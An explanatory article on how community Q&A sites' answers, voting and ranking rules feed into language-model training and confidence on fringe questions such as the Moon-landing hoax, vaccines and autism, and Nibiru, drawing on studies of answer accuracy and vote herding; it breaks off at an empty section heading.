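# How question-and-answer forums shape language models' confidence on fringe questions

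## Forums, fringe questions and what it means for a model to be confident

A community question-and-answer site ("forum" for short) is a website where members of the public ask questions, answer them, and rate the answers. The best known are Yahoo Answers (closed in 2021), Quora, the Stack Exchange network (which includes the programming site Stack Overflow), and Zhihu in China. Some of Reddit's discussion boards work the same way. People use these sites to ask about broken code and sick dogs, but also about whether NASA faked the Moon landings. Companies have used a great deal of this text to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An answer someone posted years ago may therefore still affect how a chatbot answers a similar question, and how sure it sounds.

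Activity on Stack Overflow has fallen sharply, but its old posts still have buyers and readers. Users posted 207,000 questions in March 2014 and only 1,304 in July 2026, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026). In a company post reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a senior vice-president wrote that the site's "human-validated content" helps to train and improve AI models.

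### How a question passes through a forum

Yahoo Answers users posted questions under about a thousand categories, and other users answered them. Adamic, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Knowledge Sharing and Yahoo Answers*, collected a month of posts: 1,178,983 questions and 8,452,337 answers, or about seven per question. Each user could post only one answer to a question, and users could not address one another directly. Someone who spotted a false answer could only post a rival one, which left both in the thread. Fringe subjects drew unusually long threads. Questions in Alternative Science, the category for the paranormal, got twelve answers each, while chemistry questions got about two.

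According to Stack Overflow's *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010), voting is meant to move good content to the top and incorrect content to the bottom. Voters may also reward wit or agreement. The usual measure is the vote score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. Stack Exchange ties the right to vote to reputation, the points users earn mainly when others upvote their posts. Stack Overflow (2025) gives the thresholds as 15 points for an upvote and 125 for a downvote, and describes new "free votes" that let newcomers take part sooner. For most of the site's history, users could upvote answers well before they could downvote them.

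The asker can also accept an answer, which nobody else on Stack Exchange can do. The guidance on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss the network's rules, is to pick the answer "most helpful to you, personally". Some commenters there objected that a different answer may be the best one to the question as asked. An accepted answer reflects one person's judgment, and that person usually did not know the answer beforehand. Yahoo Answers also let users choose the best answer by vote.

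Acceptance and votes matter because they set the order in which people read answers. Most Stack Exchange sites pin the accepted answer to the top. Stack Overflow stopped doing this in 2021 and now sorts by vote score alone, as its staff announced on Meta Stack Exchange.

Reddit's "best" order treats the votes cast so far as a sample of the votes that everyone would cast if they saw the comment. It then ranks each comment by a cautious estimate of its share of upvotes. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes an explanation by the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote can rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. The standard formula for such an estimate is the lower end of what statisticians call the Wilson interval:

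lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of upvotes, n is the number of votes, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Munroe's first comment gets 0.62 and his second 0.54, while a comment with a single upvote gets only 0.21. Sorting by vote score would reverse the first two, since their scores are 9 and 20. The same votes can therefore produce different top answers on different sites, which is a problem for anyone who later treats rank as a sign of quality. Reddit's readers can also choose another order, such as "controversial", which (according to the guide *What Is Reddit?*) ranks comments with many votes in both directions higher.

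Quora's ranking is harder to inspect. *Wisdom in the Social Crowd*, by Wang, Gill and colleagues, describes the site as a regular question-and-answer system with added social links between users. In a 2017 talk, *ML for Question and Answer Understanding @Quora*, Dandekar, the head of the company's language team, listed answer ranking among the tasks that Quora had given to machine learning. Quora tells advertisers that promoting an answer shows it to more people but doesn't change its position on the question's own page. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argued that popularity, more than accuracy, decides which Quora answers come top. Its example was a network of right-wing contributors in India who answered questions about "love jihad", a conspiracy theory about Muslim men and Hindu women.

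Volunteers do most of the moderation. According to an older table on Meta Stack Exchange, users of established Stack Exchange sites need 3,000 points to vote to close a question and 20,000 to vote to delete an answer with a negative score. Stack Overflow's moderators long closed questions that had no single right answer, until the site opened a format for such questions to all users (Stack Overflow, 2026).

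A few communities are much stricter. Skeptics Stack Exchange checks doubtful claims, and askers are expected to quote a claim that many people believe, according to its newcomers' guide on Skeptics Meta Stack Exchange. Answers need references that readers can follow up, and the rules bar anecdotes, testimonials and, generally, original research. Voters seem to favor answers that meet these standards. A moderator noted that, on a question about whether a person gets wetter walking or running in the rain, the answer citing an experiment had twelve times the votes of one that began by assuming the walker was a box. Reddit's nearest equivalent is r/AskHistorians, a board for academic-level answers about history. Gilbert, who studied its volunteer moderators, describes its rules as unique and strictly enforced.

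| Forum | Who may vote | What comes first by default | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | The asker, or users by vote, chose the best answer | The best answer | Optional |
| Quora | Any registered user | The company's own ranking | Optional |
| Stack Exchange | Users with enough reputation; newcomers have some free votes on Stack Overflow | The accepted answer on most sites; the highest vote score on Stack Overflow | Compulsory on Skeptics, otherwise varies |
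| Reddit's question boards | Any registered user | "Best", unless moderators or readers change it | Each board's moderators decide |
| Zhihu | Any registered user | The company's own ranking | Optional |

### Three fringe questions

A fringe question is a question about a claim that the relevant experts reject. It counts as fringe whether the asker believes the claim, fears it or wants arguments against it.

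The question "Did NASA fake the Moon landings?" is about a conspiracy theory. Twelve astronauts walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and the missions brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil. People who believe in a hoax point to a flag that seems to wave and a sky without stars. Each of these arguments fails, but they are consistent with one another because filming in a studio would explain all of these observations. The hoax is therefore a coherent error, a false answer that follows from a consistent false rule or story, as opposed to a random mistake.

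The question "Do vaccines cause autism?" concerns a pseudoscientific claim, one that looks like research. The modern form of the claim goes back to a 1998 study of twelve children, led by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. Studies of hundreds of thousands of children have since found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism.

The question "Will Nibiru hit the Earth in 2012?" refers to a supposed rogue planet that many believers expected to arrive on 21 December 2012, when a cycle of the Maya calendar ended. Astronomers had seen no such planet, and the day passed quietly. What people wrote before then is still online and still treats the date as being in the future.

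The wording of a question also matters. "When will Nibiru hit the Earth?" contains a false presupposition, an untrue claim that the question takes for granted. Anyone who replies with a date accepts that the collision will happen. Adamic and colleagues give another example from Yahoo Answers: "Can you use a RMS Multimeter for Ghost Hunting?" Answering yes or no does not challenge the assumption that ghosts exist.

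### From forum text to an assistant

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a language model. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text, and the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible token, and the training procedure adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.61. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so if one answer in a thread calls the Moon landings real and the next calls them fake, training pushes the model to predict both.

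Midtraining comes next and is shorter, with a smaller, more selective mix of text. The model is usually still trained to predict the next token, but developers give more weight to material they rate highly, such as mathematics, code and well-formed questions with answers. A forum answer selected for this stage can influence the model more than it did among the billions of pages in the first stage.

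At this point, a model mostly just continues text. Given a question about vaccines, it may add a second question or a whole imaginary thread. The later stages of training, called post-training, turn this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then have it write its own answers and reinforce those that get good ratings. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from post-training, including its readiness to say flatly that a claim is false.

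Human raters cannot read every answer, so developers often train a preference model to stand in for them. A preference model takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a score, r, such that the better-liked of two answers should score higher. A common formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When a preference model scores one answer 2 points higher than another, it gives that answer an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. The pairs of answers used to train the model can come from paid raters or from forum threads, which already contain several answers to one question and a vote score for each. A model trained on forum pairs learns which answers voters liked, whether or not they liked them for being true.

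### What "confident" can mean

People who call a chatbot confident may mean one of three things. The most technical is the probability the model gives an answer. A researcher can ask "Did NASA fake the Moon landings?", allow only "Yes" or "No", and read off the probability of each. Longer answers are harder to measure, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and the same verdict can be worded many ways. "No", "They were real" and "That's a myth" split the probability unless the researcher groups them. Ordinary users rarely see these numbers.

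Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "95 per cent" or "almost certain". This answer is also generated text, and it may not match the underlying probability.

A model's tone can also be confident, as in "No, twelve people walked on the Moon", or hedged, as in "I think the landings probably happened". Phrases such as "I think" and "I'm certain" are epistemic markers, which signal how sure a speaker is or where a claim comes from. People on forums use them constantly, and a model can pick them up as a matter of style, so it may open with "I think" even when it gives "No" a probability of 0.99.

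Calibration is how closely a model's stated or computed confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80 per cent confidence, about eighty should be correct. Tone has to be translated into numbers before its calibration can be assessed, for instance by asking readers what probability they take "probably" to mean.

Researchers commonly use two measures. For expected calibration error (ECE), they sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

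ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

The sum runs over the bins; n is the number of answers in a bin, N the total, a the share of the bin's answers that are right, and c the bin's average confidence. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error over single answers:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the confidence in an answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better on both measures. Suppose that a model gives these ten answers (the figures are invented):

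| Question | Answer | Confidence | Right? | (p − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did NASA fake the Moon landings? | No | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | No | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Is the Earth flat? | No | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Do people use only a tenth of their brains? | Yes | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| Can the naked eye see the Great Wall from the Moon? | Yes | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| Did Nibiru hit the Earth in 2012? | No | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
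| Do aircraft trails carry mind-control drugs? | No | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Can dowsing rods find water? | No | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Can the stars at birth fix a person's character? | No | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Did the Maya predict the end of the world in 2012? | Yes | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |

In the 0.9 bin, three of the five answers are right, so the gap is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3. In the 0.6 bin, four of the five are right, so the gap is |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. The squared errors for the ten answers add up to 2.65, which gives a Brier score of 0.265. Lower Brier scores are better, so this model does slightly worse than one that put 0.5 on every answer, which would score 0.25.

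Both measures can mislead. A model with the same seven right answers that wrote "70 per cent" every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21, although a reader could not use its confidence to tell which answers to trust. Small samples also make the results unstable: one more right answer in the 0.9 bin would cut the ECE from 0.25 to 0.15. The right answer to a fringe question is often "no", so a model that denied everything with full confidence would get a perfect result on a test made up only of false claims. A fair test also needs some surprising claims that are true, because the same model would get those wrong.

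### Confidence is not debunking

Debunking is saying that a claim is false and giving the reasons. Answering only "No" when asked whether vaccines cause autism is correct and confident, but it isn't debunking because it gives no reasons. "Most scientists see no link between vaccines and autism, though some parents disagree" accurately reports opinion, but it hedges on a question the evidence has settled and omits that evidence. A model can also be fluent, certain and wrong, as when it explains in detail which studio NASA used to fake the Moon landings. Such errors are easier to miss when the answer presupposes the false claim instead of stating it. "Nobody knows exactly when Nibiru will arrive" sounds modest, but it expresses doubt only about the date, not about whether Nibiru will arrive at all.

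Good calibration may require a model to hedge on an open scientific question. But the evidence that the Moon landings happened supports a probability very close to 1, so "probably" understates the case.

### The chain from forum to model

A forum can shape what a chatbot tells someone about Nibiru only through a series of steps. People write answers, good or bad, and votes and the sorting rule move some of them up the page. Companies that assemble training text copy the threads, and may drop low-scoring answers or keep the votes as data. A model trained on contradictory answers assigns some probability to each and also picks up habits of phrasing. Post-training then changes those probabilities and habits. Finally, a person reads the chatbot's reply and may or may not believe it.

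Evidence about one link does not establish the next. A forum's bad answers about vaccines would do little damage through training if filters removed them or post-training overrode them. Training data also includes newspapers, encyclopaedias and textbooks that cover the same topics as forums, such as the Moon landings. If a model repeats a mistake that was popular on Yahoo Answers, that does not necessarily mean it learned the mistake there.

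## Content studies: how accurate forum answers are

Researchers judge the answers on a forum by grading a sample of them. Some employ nurses, doctors or librarians as graders, while others apply a list of codes themselves. They may grade single answers, only the answers that askers chose as best, or whole threads. These studies assess the forum text itself, which is where a forum's influence on a model begins. The grades depend on the criteria, and an answer can score low for leaving things out or giving no references even if everything in it is true.

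### Four sites compared

Shachaf (2010), in *Answer Reliability on Q&A Sites*, examined 1,522 questions and all their answers from four sites: 584 questions from Yahoo Answers, 605 from WikiAnswers, 256 from Amazon's Askville and 77 from the Wikipedia Reference Desk, where volunteers answer readers' questions. For the first three sites, programs collected new questions over 24 hours in September 2008 and the answers that arrived in the next 18 days. The Reference Desk questions came from a pilot study of posts from April 2007. Shachaf has since published under the name Fichman, and a journal version of the comparison appeared in 2011.

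Shachaf coded an answer as accurate if it was correct, complete if it dealt with every part of the question in enough detail, and verifiable if it gave a link or reference. She graded all the replies to a question as a set. On Yahoo Answers and Askville, which marked one reply as the best answer, she also graded that reply alone.

| | Yahoo Answers | Askville | WikiAnswers | Wikipedia Reference Desk |
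|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that got any answer | 85% | 74% | 16% | 96% |
| All replies: accurate | 32% | 47% | 53% | 56% |
| All replies: complete | 75% | 84% | 77% | 63% |
| All replies: verifiable | 25% | 43% | 6% | 76% |
| Best answer: accurate | 37% | 50% | – | – |
| Best answer: complete | 60% | 82% | – | – |
| Best answer: verifiable | 9% | 39% | – | – |

Yahoo Answers was the most popular of the four and the least accurate. In her abstract, Shachaf also calls it the least complete and least verifiable, but in her figures the Reference Desk ranks last for completeness and WikiAnswers ranks last for references. WikiAnswers was nearly as accurate as the Reference Desk although its users rarely cited anything, so references are a poor way to compare the accuracy of sites.

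Her statistical tests are hard to rely on. They assume 400 cases for the four sites together and 200 for each comparison with best answers, and treating the percentages as counts out of 100 exactly reproduces her Yahoo Answers results for completeness and references. Her test for differences in accuracy between the sites gave a p-value of 0.07, which is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger with the actual numbers of answered questions, 497 on Yahoo Answers and 74 on the Reference Desk. The 24-point gap in accuracy between those two sites is then about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

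Shachaf recorded whether each Yahoo Answers thread contained a correct answer. Some of the 68 per cent that lacked one may have contained false answers, but others may have contained only jokes, opinions or replies that missed the point.

Payment seems to have improved answers. The field study *Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites* (2008) found that answers were typically better on Google Answers, where askers paid, than on the free sites, and that higher payments brought better answers. Google closed Google Answers in 2006.

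### Health answers

Much of the grading has focused on health questions. In *Quality and clarity of health information on Q&A sites*, Chu, Huang and colleagues (2018) had registered nurses and library professionals judge 238 answers from Yahoo Answers, 126 in English and 112 in Chinese. They used eight criteria: accuracy, completeness, relevance, readability, verifiability, professional advice, usefulness and freedom from advertising. By these standards, 46 per cent of the answers were poor. Only 60 per cent of the best answers picked by users matched the professionals' choices.

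The 46 per cent reflects eight criteria, only one of which was accuracy, so it is not an error rate. Chu and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is what people come to the site for. Answers mix medical information with emotional support, and the two can conflict. For example, telling a frightened person that everything will be fine may be kind, but it is also a medical prediction that could be wrong.

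Ordinary users and professionals also seem to grade by different standards. In *Quality of health answers in social Q&A* (2012), 40 librarians, 40 nurses and 40 Yahoo Answers users rated the same 400 health answers on ten criteria. The librarians and nurses did not differ significantly, but both groups gave lower ratings than the users on most criteria. The sample was probably better than the site's typical answers. According to Worrall and Oh's *The place of health information and socio-emotional support*, the researchers kept only best answers of at least thirty words and removed those with sexual jokes or other inappropriate content. Each person rated ten answers, so each answer got only one rating from each group, which is enough to compare the groups but not to say much about any single answer.

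Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) came to a more favorable conclusion in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*. They chose 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit, the British parents' site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. Eight doctors and nine people without medical training scored the threads on how accurate, complete, sensible and useful the replies were, and on whether a reader would act appropriately. Totals ran from 5 (best) to 25 (worst). Of 78 full assessments, 63 scored 15 or better and only three scored in the worst band, from 21 to 25.

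These results may be better partly because the assessors graded whole threads. An assessor may reasonably call a thread sound if a good correction follows a bad reply, but grading each reply separately would count the bad one. The difference also matters for training data, because a developer might use a whole thread or only one answer from it. The sample was small, and Cole and colleagues hand-picked threads with questions that someone could have taken to a doctor. Even doctors disagreed, with one giving a thread about HIV and depression 15 points and another giving it 21. Chickenpox accounted for 17 of the 20 lowest ratings, so results for one health topic may not carry over to another.

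Vaccines are the health topic closest to fringe questions, but there is little evidence on how accurate forum answers about them are. Yadegarians, Meng and colleagues (2015), in *Online vaccine information in knowledge exchange social websites*, collected 500 American vaccine questions that had best answers and evaluated them for accuracy. Their conference abstract describes the method but gives no accuracy figures, and no full paper seems to have followed. Two later studies used larger samples but don't report what share of answers were wrong. *Vaccine information seeking on social Q&A services* (2020) used 4,910 questions from Yahoo Answers and a Facebook group, and classed answers as for or against vaccination. Fu (2025), in *Enhancing vaccine communication in social Q&A*, examined which features predicted that an asker would accept an answer on Medical Sciences Stack Exchange.

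Researchers cannot judge an answer's accuracy by its tone; they have to grade its content. Technion's *Trusting Online Vaccine Info* describes a study in which 694 Americans rated how much they trusted the writers of 600 vaccine answers from Yahoo Answers. One writer, a self-described nurse, insisted that there was "NO WAY you can get HPV from the shot". That is correct, because the vaccine contains no live virus. But someone who believed that vaccines cause autism could have written with the same certainty.

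### Politics, religion and false claims

*The Impact of Question Type and Topic on Misinformation and Trolling* (Fichman and Brill, 2021) has the graded sample closest to fringe questions. The sample dates from the day of the 2016 American presidential election and contains 2,000 answers to 120 Yahoo Answers questions. Half of the answers came from Politics & Government and half from Society & Culture. One coder labeled every post and a second labeled a sample, and the two agreed 89 per cent of the time.

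In one study, researchers classed 8 per cent of posts as misinformation, meaning unintentional falsehoods, and 6 per cent as disinformation, meaning deliberate ones. False claims were much more common in politics, where 111 of 1,000 answers contained misinformation and 99 contained disinformation, compared with 51 and 31 in culture. Although only a modest share of answers were false, the questions drew so many that 76 of the 120 (63 per cent) got at least one false answer.

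Some of the posts that Fichman and Brill quote contain plainly fringe claims. One writer said Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Another writer advised being far away on 17 December, when Russia would supposedly bomb a missile base in Romania. The coders had to guess whether each writer believed the claim, which is hard on a site where they judged a third of posts sarcastic. The combined figure of about 14 per cent is therefore more reliable than the split between honest mistakes and lies.

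Only 24 posts, about 1 per cent, were coded as accurate. About three quarters of the questions asked for opinions, and many of the replies were insults or jokes, so most posts were neither accurate nor inaccurate. This is a good reason not to infer from Shachaf's 32 per cent that the rest were inaccurate. The code for verifiability should also be interpreted carefully, as one of the answers that received it cited a psalm to settle a point about the Holy Spirit.

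None of these samples can be used to estimate an error rate for fringe questions, because the researchers drew them by site, date or broad category and did not look for threads about the Moon landings or Nibiru. The samples are also old, so they are weak evidence of what people write on Reddit or Quora now. Most of the answers come from Yahoo Answers, and the largest comparison used posts from 2007 and 2008.

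Fichman and Brill found that, in most cases, questions that contained misinformation drew more of it in their answers. Part of the problem with fringe questions may therefore start with the asker.

### Questions that contain a mistake

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) measured how common false presuppositions are in questions on r/explainlikeimfive, a Reddit board where people ask for simple explanations. Of the 8,466 questions labeled, 26 per cent contained a false presupposition, as did 25 per cent of those in the test set.

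The annotators saw each question with its most upvoted reply and did not check the question against textbooks. They first discarded questions that were subjective, uninformative or too dependent on personal experience. For the rest, they judged whether the reply pointed out a false presupposition. If it did, they wrote down the presupposition and a correction, each as a short statement. Two people worked on every question independently, and when they disagreed, a third joined and the majority decided.

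One question in the set was about hard disks. The asker had noticed that a one-terabyte disk offers only about 930 gigabytes, and wanted to know what uses the other 70. The wording invites an answer that names something, such as hidden system files, and a reply of that sort would sound helpful and informed. But nothing is using the space. Disk makers count a terabyte as 1000⁴ bytes, while many computers count a gigabyte as 1024³ bytes:

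1000⁴ / 1024³ ≈ 931

The same disk is reported as a smaller number. The top reply explained this and so rejected the premise, but it gave the size as 0.93 tebibytes (units of 1024⁴ bytes) instead of the correct 0.91.

Questions like this put pressure on the person answering because speakers normally leave unstated the assumptions they expect listeners to share, and a direct answer, such as a date for Nibiru, accepts those assumptions. Yu and colleagues follow an older proposal in linguistics that the proper reply is to deny the question's presupposition. In a sample of 50 cases from this board, 68 per cent of the top-voted replies signaled the denial with particular words, usually a negation but sometimes "actually" or "You are mistaken". Four fifths of these signals came in the first sentence.

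The method's obvious weakness is that it treats the top reply as the truth. If the person who wrote that reply shared the asker's mistake, the annotators would have had no reason to record a false presupposition, so the 25 per cent figure could be too low. It could also be too high, because the annotators counted partial corrections as well as full ones. Yu and colleagues note that another team, working with questions from the same board, got 10 per cent after leaving out partial corrections.

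A further test showed how much the labels depend on that reply. People who could see it scored 85.1 out of 100 at spotting false presuppositions, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. People who instead had to search the web, without using Reddit or Quora, scored 70.9. Yu and colleagues reviewed 44 of the second group's errors. The official label was wrong in five cases, and the information on the web was inconsistent in ten. Many of the rest were due to ambiguous wording.

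Most of the published examples are ordinary misunderstandings about steam, electricity or Newton's laws. Someone who asks how power plants store current has no personal stake in the answer and will probably accept a correction, but someone who asks when Nibiru will arrive may be frightened, or may already think that anyone who says it isn't coming is lying.

### The doomsday questions of 2012

The Nibiru story began with Zecharia Sitchin, who wrote several books about the ancient Mesopotamian civilization of Sumer, including *The Twelfth Planet* (1976). Morrison (2009) reports in *Nibiru and Doomsday 2012* that Sitchin claimed to have found and translated Sumerian documents about a planet called Nibiru that circles the Sun every 3,600 years. Scholars who study the texts disagree with him. Nibiru is a name from Babylonian astrology, and the Sumerians left few records about astronomy.

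The claim that the planet endangered Earth came from a different person, the self-declared psychic Nancy Lieder. She wrote on her website that aliens from the star Zeta Reticuli had warned her of a catastrophe involving the planet, and she predicted it for May 2003. When nothing happened, believers moved the date to December 2012. They connected it with the Maya calendar only later, which gave the prophecy an exact day. Morrison compared the Maya claim to treating the last page of his desk calendar as a prediction of Armageddon.

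David Morrison, the senior scientist of the NASA Astrobiology Institute, answered questions from the public on a NASA site called Ask an Astrobiologist. The first questions about 2012 surprised him when they arrived in 2007 or 2008. By June 2009 he had received nearly a thousand questions about Nibiru and 2012 and posted more than 200 answers, about one for every five questions. Shortly before the supposed doomsday, the totals were over 5,000 questions and over 400 answers, according to NPR's *Ask A NASA Astrobiologist About Dec. 21 'Doomsday'* (2012), so the ratio had fallen to about 8 per cent. Many questions repeated earlier ones, so one answer could serve several people. Morrison eventually grouped the most common questions into a list of twenty.

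Some of the people who wrote were curious, and others were angry. In Skeptic's *2012 and Counting*, Morrison quotes one who asked, "Why are you lying about Nibiru? Everyone knows it is coming." Many were afraid. Morrison told NPR that the simplest question was "Will we have Christmas this year?" Some said they were thinking of suicide. One person, whose only friend was a little dog, wanted to know when to have the dog put to sleep so that it wouldn't suffer.

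Many of the questions on Morrison's list assume something false. One person demanded to know how he could deny that Nibiru exists when NASA had discovered it in 1983. The claim grew out of a real survey. A NASA satellite surveyed the sky in infrared light that year and cataloged 350,000 sources, and a 1984 paper discussed several that astronomers could not yet identify. By 1987, astronomers had shown that these were distant galaxies, apart from one wisp of dust. A bare "no" would not have explained a newspaper story about a tenth planet. Morrison explained where the story came from, what the objects were, and why none of them was a planet.

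Another person asked why NASA kept the orbit of Eris secret. Eris is a real dwarf planet, its orbit is public, and it never comes within about four billion miles of Earth. Someone else asked why NASA would have built a telescope at the South Pole if not to track Nibiru. NASA did not build the telescope, which was a radio telescope and could not take ordinary pictures. Morrison added that no object could be visible only from the South Pole, since anything due south of Earth could be seen from the whole southern hemisphere.

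Sometimes the asker had noticed something real. Google Sky, an online map of the sky, did have a blank rectangle in the constellation Orion, and there was a rumor that someone had blacked out Nibiru. Morrison asked a friend at Google and learned that software had made a mistake when joining the images. The answer is only a paragraph long, but it took more effort than most forum volunteers would give a stranger's question.

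The Nibiru story is also a coherent error, but its claims fit together less well than those of the Moon hoax. Believers said that the planet was hidden behind the Sun, visible only from the south, or too faint for anything but large telescopes. Some of the same websites had photographs that supposedly showed it nearly as bright as the Sun, most of which showed reflections inside the camera lens. The idea of a cover-up held the claims together, because it can explain any missing evidence. Morrison replied that thousands of astronomers around the world, many of them amateurs, would be following such a planet and that no government could silence them all. He also told people to go outside and look, because by late 2012 a planet on its way to Earth would have been the brightest thing in the sky after the Sun and Moon.

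One expert wrote the answers on Ask an Astrobiologist, and no one else could post a competing reply, so it was not a community forum. The NASA totals therefore show how strong the demand for answers was, but not how well the public answered such questions elsewhere. On Yahoo Answers, anyone could reply to the same question, including people who believed the fringe claim.

Morrison did not expect the worries to end when the day passed. He told NPR that some people would just decide that it would happen a year or two later. The date had already moved once, and in 2008 many websites claimed that Nibiru would be visible to the naked eye by spring 2009.

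### Forums that require evidence

Some forums attract fringe questions and still produce careful answers. Reddit hosts one board for conspiracy theories and another, r/DebunkThis, for testing them. Both run on the same software, but their members and moderators tolerate different posts.

Skeptics Stack Exchange deals with false presuppositions partly through its rules for questions. According to its newcomers' guide, *I am a new user here on Skeptics.SE*, a good question quotes a claim, expresses some doubt about it and asks if it is true. "When will Nibiru hit the Earth?" doesn't fit that format. The asker would have to write something like "This website says that Nibiru will hit the Earth in 2012. Is that right?" This version states the claim explicitly, so "no" answers the question directly.

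Skeptics Stack Exchange requires references even in answers that rely on logic, which must give evidence for their assumptions. In 2023 a commenter proposed stating explicitly that this rule also covers answers that reject a question's premise, so that nobody could dismiss a claim by reasoning alone. Answers may challenge the scientific consensus, but they must meet the same standard. According to the site's guide, these requirements make answers much harder to write.

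The rules of r/AskHistorians grew out of problems that appeared as the board expanded. According to *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (2023), its members saw users upvote Holocaust denial, denial of the genocide of American Indians, and the Lost Cause, a myth that plays down slavery as the reason for the American Civil War. The moderators began removing posts, even though many people on Reddit regarded this as an attack on free speech.

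The present rules of r/AskHistorians, as listed in *MoMoE* (2025), forbid speculation and anecdotes and require commenters to know something about the topic. Bergen reports in *Perspectives on History* (2016) that the board also bars questions with implicit assumptions or biases, and that moderators often prompt people to rephrase poorly framed questions. This stops some false presuppositions before anyone can answer them. Moderators mark users as specialists only after judging three of their answers; a university degree is not enough. A ban on politics from the last twenty years keeps many current conspiracy theories off the board. On another board, r/science, the rules call for evidence from anyone who dismisses an established finding.

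Despite its strict rules, r/AskHistorians had more than 400,000 subscribers when Bergen wrote about it, and Howlett, Gilbert and colleagues put the number at 1.9 million in *Digital Platforms and Public History*. The accuracy of its answers is harder to judge. Much of what outsiders know about the board comes from its own moderators, and the accounts of r/AskHistorians and Skeptics Stack Exchange describe the rules and how people enforce them but include no graded sample of answers to compare with Shachaf's. Compulsory references and active moderators seem likely to raise accuracy, but the size of the effect is unknown.

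Scientists on the Chinese site Zhihu debunk claims without such rules to support them. Many people in China distrust genetically modified food, and biologists have spent more than a decade telling them that it is safe to eat. A researcher who studied questions and answers on the subject reported in Sixth Tone (*Chinese Scientists Are Speaking Out Online. Is Anyone Listening?*) that scientists on Zhihu mostly interacted with other scientists, and members of the public with one another.

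The researcher attributed this partly to how the scientists wrote. One answer described papayas as "PRSV-resistant" without explaining that PRSV is a virus that attacks the fruit, and gave the writer's qualifications only as "I work in synbio", short for synthetic biology. Some scientists wrote "we" for themselves and "you" for everyone else. The article includes no sample size or accuracy ratings, so it is better evidence about readership than about accuracy. Its author warns that people who can't follow the experts will turn to someone easier to understand, even if less reliable.

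## Voting studies: what rises to the top

Readers of long threads pay most attention to the answers near the top, and on most forums votes largely determine which answers appear there. Developers have also used votes to filter training text and to label which of two answers people prefer. A high score serves these purposes well only if voters reward accuracy.

An answer's votes can also depend on when it was posted and who wrote it. An early answer collects votes while it has few rivals. Those votes lift it above later answers, so more people see it (position bias), and some may upvote it because others already have (social influence, or herding). Stack Exchange shows the writer's reputation and badges beside each answer, so a well-known user may get votes that a newcomer would not get for the same words (reputation bias).

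The effects of early votes and high placement are hard to measure because good answers tend to get both. If an answer with ten votes goes on to get fifty more, the first ten may have caused the rest, or the answer may simply be good. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a post about an experiment he helped run, gives this problem as the reason for assigning votes at random.

### Random first votes

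Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran that experiment for five months on a news site whose users comment on stories and vote on one another's comments. They cannot name the site for legal reasons, but Aral told MIT News that it works much like Reddit. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to three groups. According to the encyclopedia article *Social influence bias*, 4,049 received a fake upvote and 1,942 a fake downvote. The rest were controls and got no fake vote.

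The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than the first person to see a control comment. This increase is relative, so if 5 in 100 viewers would normally upvote a comment, 6 or 7 would upvote one with a fake upvote. The small advantage accumulated, and these comments ended with ratings 25 per cent higher on average. According to a passage of the paper quoted in the forum post *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system*, viewers did not downvote these comments more often than the controls, so downvotes did not correct the inflated scores.

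Fake downvotes had little lasting effect. Some viewers added their own downvotes, but others responded with upvotes, and Taylor reports that the two reactions canceled out in the final ratings.

Herding also varied by topic, appearing under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, information technology, general news or "fun". The economist Matthew Jackson asked in MIT News whether this was because some topics are more subjective or emotional. If so, herding could be strong on questions about vaccines or whether the Moon landings were faked, which are more emotional than questions about broken code. But the researchers did not grade the comments for accuracy, and a fake upvote would presumably help a true comment as much as a false one.

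A similar experiment on Reddit had different results. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), random upvotes raised the final scores of posts by 11 per cent on average but had no effect on the scores of comments. Random downvotes cut the scores of posts by 5 per cent and those of comments by 37 per cent, so Reddit's users reinforced the random downvotes instead of correcting them. This may be partly because Reddit sorts comments by their votes. A downvote on a new comment lowers the score beside it and can also push it down the page, and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

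### Position on Stack Exchange

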